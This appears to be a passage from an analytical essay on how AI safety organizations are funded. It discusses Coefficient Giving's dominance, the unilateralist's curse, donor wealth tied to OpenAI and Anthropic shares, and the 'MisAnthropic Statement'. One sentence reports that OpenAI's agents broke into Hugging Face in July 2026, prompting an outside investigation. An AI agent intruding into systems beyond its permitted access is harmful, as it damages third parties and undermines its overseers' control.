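Coefficient Giving remains the largest funder in every row, and even the lowest index is well above 0.18. The fall in concentration since 2025 could be large, or it could be small if most of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to subjects that AI risk organizations don't work on.

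### Why the largest funder wants company

Coefficient Giving, first called GiveWell Labs and then Open Philanthropy, agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. In October 2025, the month before it took its current name, it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an appeal for other donors. It now wants to add to other people's giving as well as spend Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

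According to the appeal, Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, sometimes declines grants that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding. For instance, some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for the foundation. Staff also admitted that they had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and they were glad that AISTOF had been funding such work in the meantime.

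These gaps explain Coefficient Giving's claim that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. A funder's marginal grant is the least promising one it still thinks worth making. If Good Ventures turns down an excellent project for reasons unrelated to its quality, another donor can fund it and do far more good per dollar than Good Ventures' marginal grant. The claim doesn't mean that outside donors do better than Good Ventures on average. Coefficient Giving was also recruiting donors when it made the claim, and it hasn't shown its calculation.

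Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, which gives a new donor extra leverage. If a group wants no more than half its income from Good Ventures and has reached that limit, each additional $1 million it raises elsewhere lets it accept another $1 million from Good Ventures. In an ordinary matching challenge, the large donor might have given the money anyway. Here the grantee's own limit holds the money back, so a new donation is more likely to bring in money the group would not otherwise have received.

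But the whole field can't stay within this limit while one funder supplies most of the money. If every group within the limit got exactly half its money from Coefficient Giving, and every other group got all of it there, the groups over the limit would have to receive 44% of the total for Coefficient Giving to supply 72%. Any other split would give them a larger share. If Coefficient Giving supplied 56%, the minimum would be 12%. Groups with government grants or many small donors can depend less on one funder than these figures suggest, because the list leaves out that income, but in 2025 a large part of the field must have got most of its philanthropic money from a single organization.

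Coefficient Giving also thinks that a policy group's donors affect how people receive its advice, so right-of-centre groups benefit from donors who are recognizably right of centre, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. Seeking such donors is a sensible but incomplete response to critics such as David Sacks, who complained that one set of billionaires was behind hundreds of groups. By October 2025 Coefficient Giving's partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. A donor who follows that advice adds a second name to a group's list of supporters, but the same staff may have recommended both gifts. The index counts separate budgets, so it doesn't show when donors share advisers.

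### The case against more funders

Lewars would prefer two Coefficient Givings of the present size to one twice as large. If one had a scandal, or collapsed as FTX did, the other would survive. One organization is also unlikely to be good at judging both $100 million and $100,000 grants, which need different speeds and amounts of checking. And he doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so a sudden rise in donations could leave money unspent.

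Lewars acknowledges that new foundations would probably hire experienced grantmakers away from existing ones, because there are so few. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, while the other ten funders on the list have about 40 between them. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million with a team of two. Lewars expects less experienced funders to do worse at first, but thinks this is worth accepting for a better field later. If the new foundations all recruit from effective altruism, they may repeat the opinions of existing funders. He suggests recruiting more widely, and mentions the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who have recently lost their jobs.

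Several funders can also unknowingly pay for the same thing twice. The S-process prevents this among the recommenders for Tallinn's fund, but separate foundations have to talk to one another to avoid it, which takes time.

The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford described. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. If fourteen funders think a project is dangerous and one thinks it is wonderful, the project still gets funded.

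A simple calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose funders judge projects independently, and any one of them can pay for a whole project. Suppose each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 50% chance of recognizing a good project that looks odd.

| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that someone funds the odd but good one |
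|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 15 | 79% | over 99% |

Lewars answers that there is enough money for fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient Giving's size, which is much safer than having hundreds. This seems only slightly reassuring, because the table shows most of the damage already happening by fifteen funders. Two or three large funders would bring most of the benefit at much less risk.

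His better answer is that funders can share their assessments. If five funders agreed to pay for a project only when at least three of them approved, the chance of funding the harmful one would fall below 1%, far lower than with a single funder. He argues that a lone funder "can never be talked down". However, the odd but good project would have only a 50% chance of funding, no better than with one funder. The S-process makes the opposite choice, since one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. Funders therefore have to weigh the risk of funding harmful projects against the risk of missing good but unusual ones.

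### Money from AI company shares

According to Lewars, only the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the co-founders of the AI companies are rich enough to create a true peer for Coefficient Giving. His proposal to reduce the field's dependence on one fortune would therefore make it partly dependent on two companies instead.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, uses a similar figure. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, about twenty times what the listed funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field's income would roughly double. The estimate assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell shares to the public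 at high prices, and much of the money will go to health and other causes.

Such a fortune can lose value quickly, as has since happened with Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it closed the first day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its value was closer to $1 trillion nine days later. At $1 trillion, shares worth $100 million at the first close would have been worth less than $60 million. Staff may also have to wait for lock-up periods to end before they can sell.

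Adding foundations doesn't make funding more stable if they all own the same shares. Suppose ten equal foundations each have a budget that typically rises or falls by 50% in a year. If the budgets move independently, gains partly offset losses, and the total typically moves by about 16% (50% divided by the square root of ten). If all ten budgets rise and fall with the same company's shares, the total typically moves by the full 50%. The concentration index is 0.1 in both cases. MIRI's fundraisers had the same weakness on a small scale when many of its donors held cryptocurrency.

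The Next Web reaches the gloomier conclusion that the budget for auditing AI companies would shrink just when audits mattered most. Whether that happens depends on why prices fall. If investors lose interest because AI is less useful than they hoped, there may be less to audit. An accident would be more dangerous, because it could make independent investigation urgent while also cutting the investigators' income.

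Lewars proposes that donors sell some of their shares and commit money for two years at a time, but few seem eager to do so. When Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Keeping the shares paid off at first, which probably made selling look even less attractive.

The other problem is that these donors own stakes in the companies that the grantees examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from the evaluation group METR. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November, so Redwood had a large source of income that OpenAI did not control. Berger defends this arrangement by saying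 that governments move slowly and that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". A group with a similar grant from the OpenAI Foundation would find it much more awkward to investigate OpenAI, because the foundation owns about a quarter of the company and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience team.

Coefficient Giving has its own ties to the AI companies. Dario Amodei, who advised it on MIRI's research and FLI's grants, now runs Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who led its research team on the arrival and dangers of powerful AI, left in autumn 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He says he showed his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. These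 ties don't show that any grant was misdirected, since people who worry about AI have few employers to choose from and many of them know one another. But a group funded by Coefficient Giving could reasonably wonder how the funder's staff would react to criticism of Anthropic.

The ideas-first view is more favorable to the new donors. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. They believed in the cause before they were rich, much as Tallinn did, and may well want to fund criticism of their own employer. The first public test of whether grantees will believe that came in the week Anthropic's shares went on sale.

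### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public attack on Anthropic called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories a rare coalition.

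*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges by the organizers. They said Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it. They said that in February it had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models, by dropping promises to pause on its own. They also said it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

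About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the AI safety movement, as well as Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Nate Soares of MIRI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Bill McKibben, one of the sceptics at the first Singularity Summit, also signed.

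Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, has said that some people who supported the statement feared losing funding if they signed. If he is right, this is what the dependence view predicts, since a group that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff can be deterred just by imagining how they would feel about its signature.

The claim is hard to check. Hendrycks was describing other people's motives, and as an organizer he had a reason to explain away missing names. Anyone who kept quiet out of fear also has good reason not to say so now.

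The names do offer some indirect evidence. Several of the leaders who signed had little funding to lose. FLI refuses Anthropic's money and runs on what remains of Buterin's gift, and MIRI had just tripled its reserves. The founders of PauseAI and the Midas Project also signed, but they were unlikely to be counting on money from shareholders of the AI companies they campaign against. None of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website listed an affiliation with Redwood, the research group Epoch AI, or the training programmes MATS and BlueDot, all four of which Coefficient Giving had cited as successes in its appeal for more funders.

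That pattern fits Hendrycks's claim, but it also fits other explanations. FLI and MIRI have been calling for a halt for years and would probably have signed regardless of their funding. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models needs access to them and a reputation for fairness, so it might refuse to sign a statement against any company. Other groups may disagree with the statement. According to the statement's own introduction, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, so a critic of the whole industry could think it unfair to single out one company. Some people connected with the absent groups may also be among the several hundred signatories whose names were not displayed.

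Anthropic has responded to the accusation of hypocrisy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could also succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. The spokesperson did not address the question of money, which Anthropic could hardly settle anyway because its employees will decide for themselves where to give their shares. The most useful evidence would be where they give. If some of them fund organizations whose leaders signed, later critics will have less to fear.
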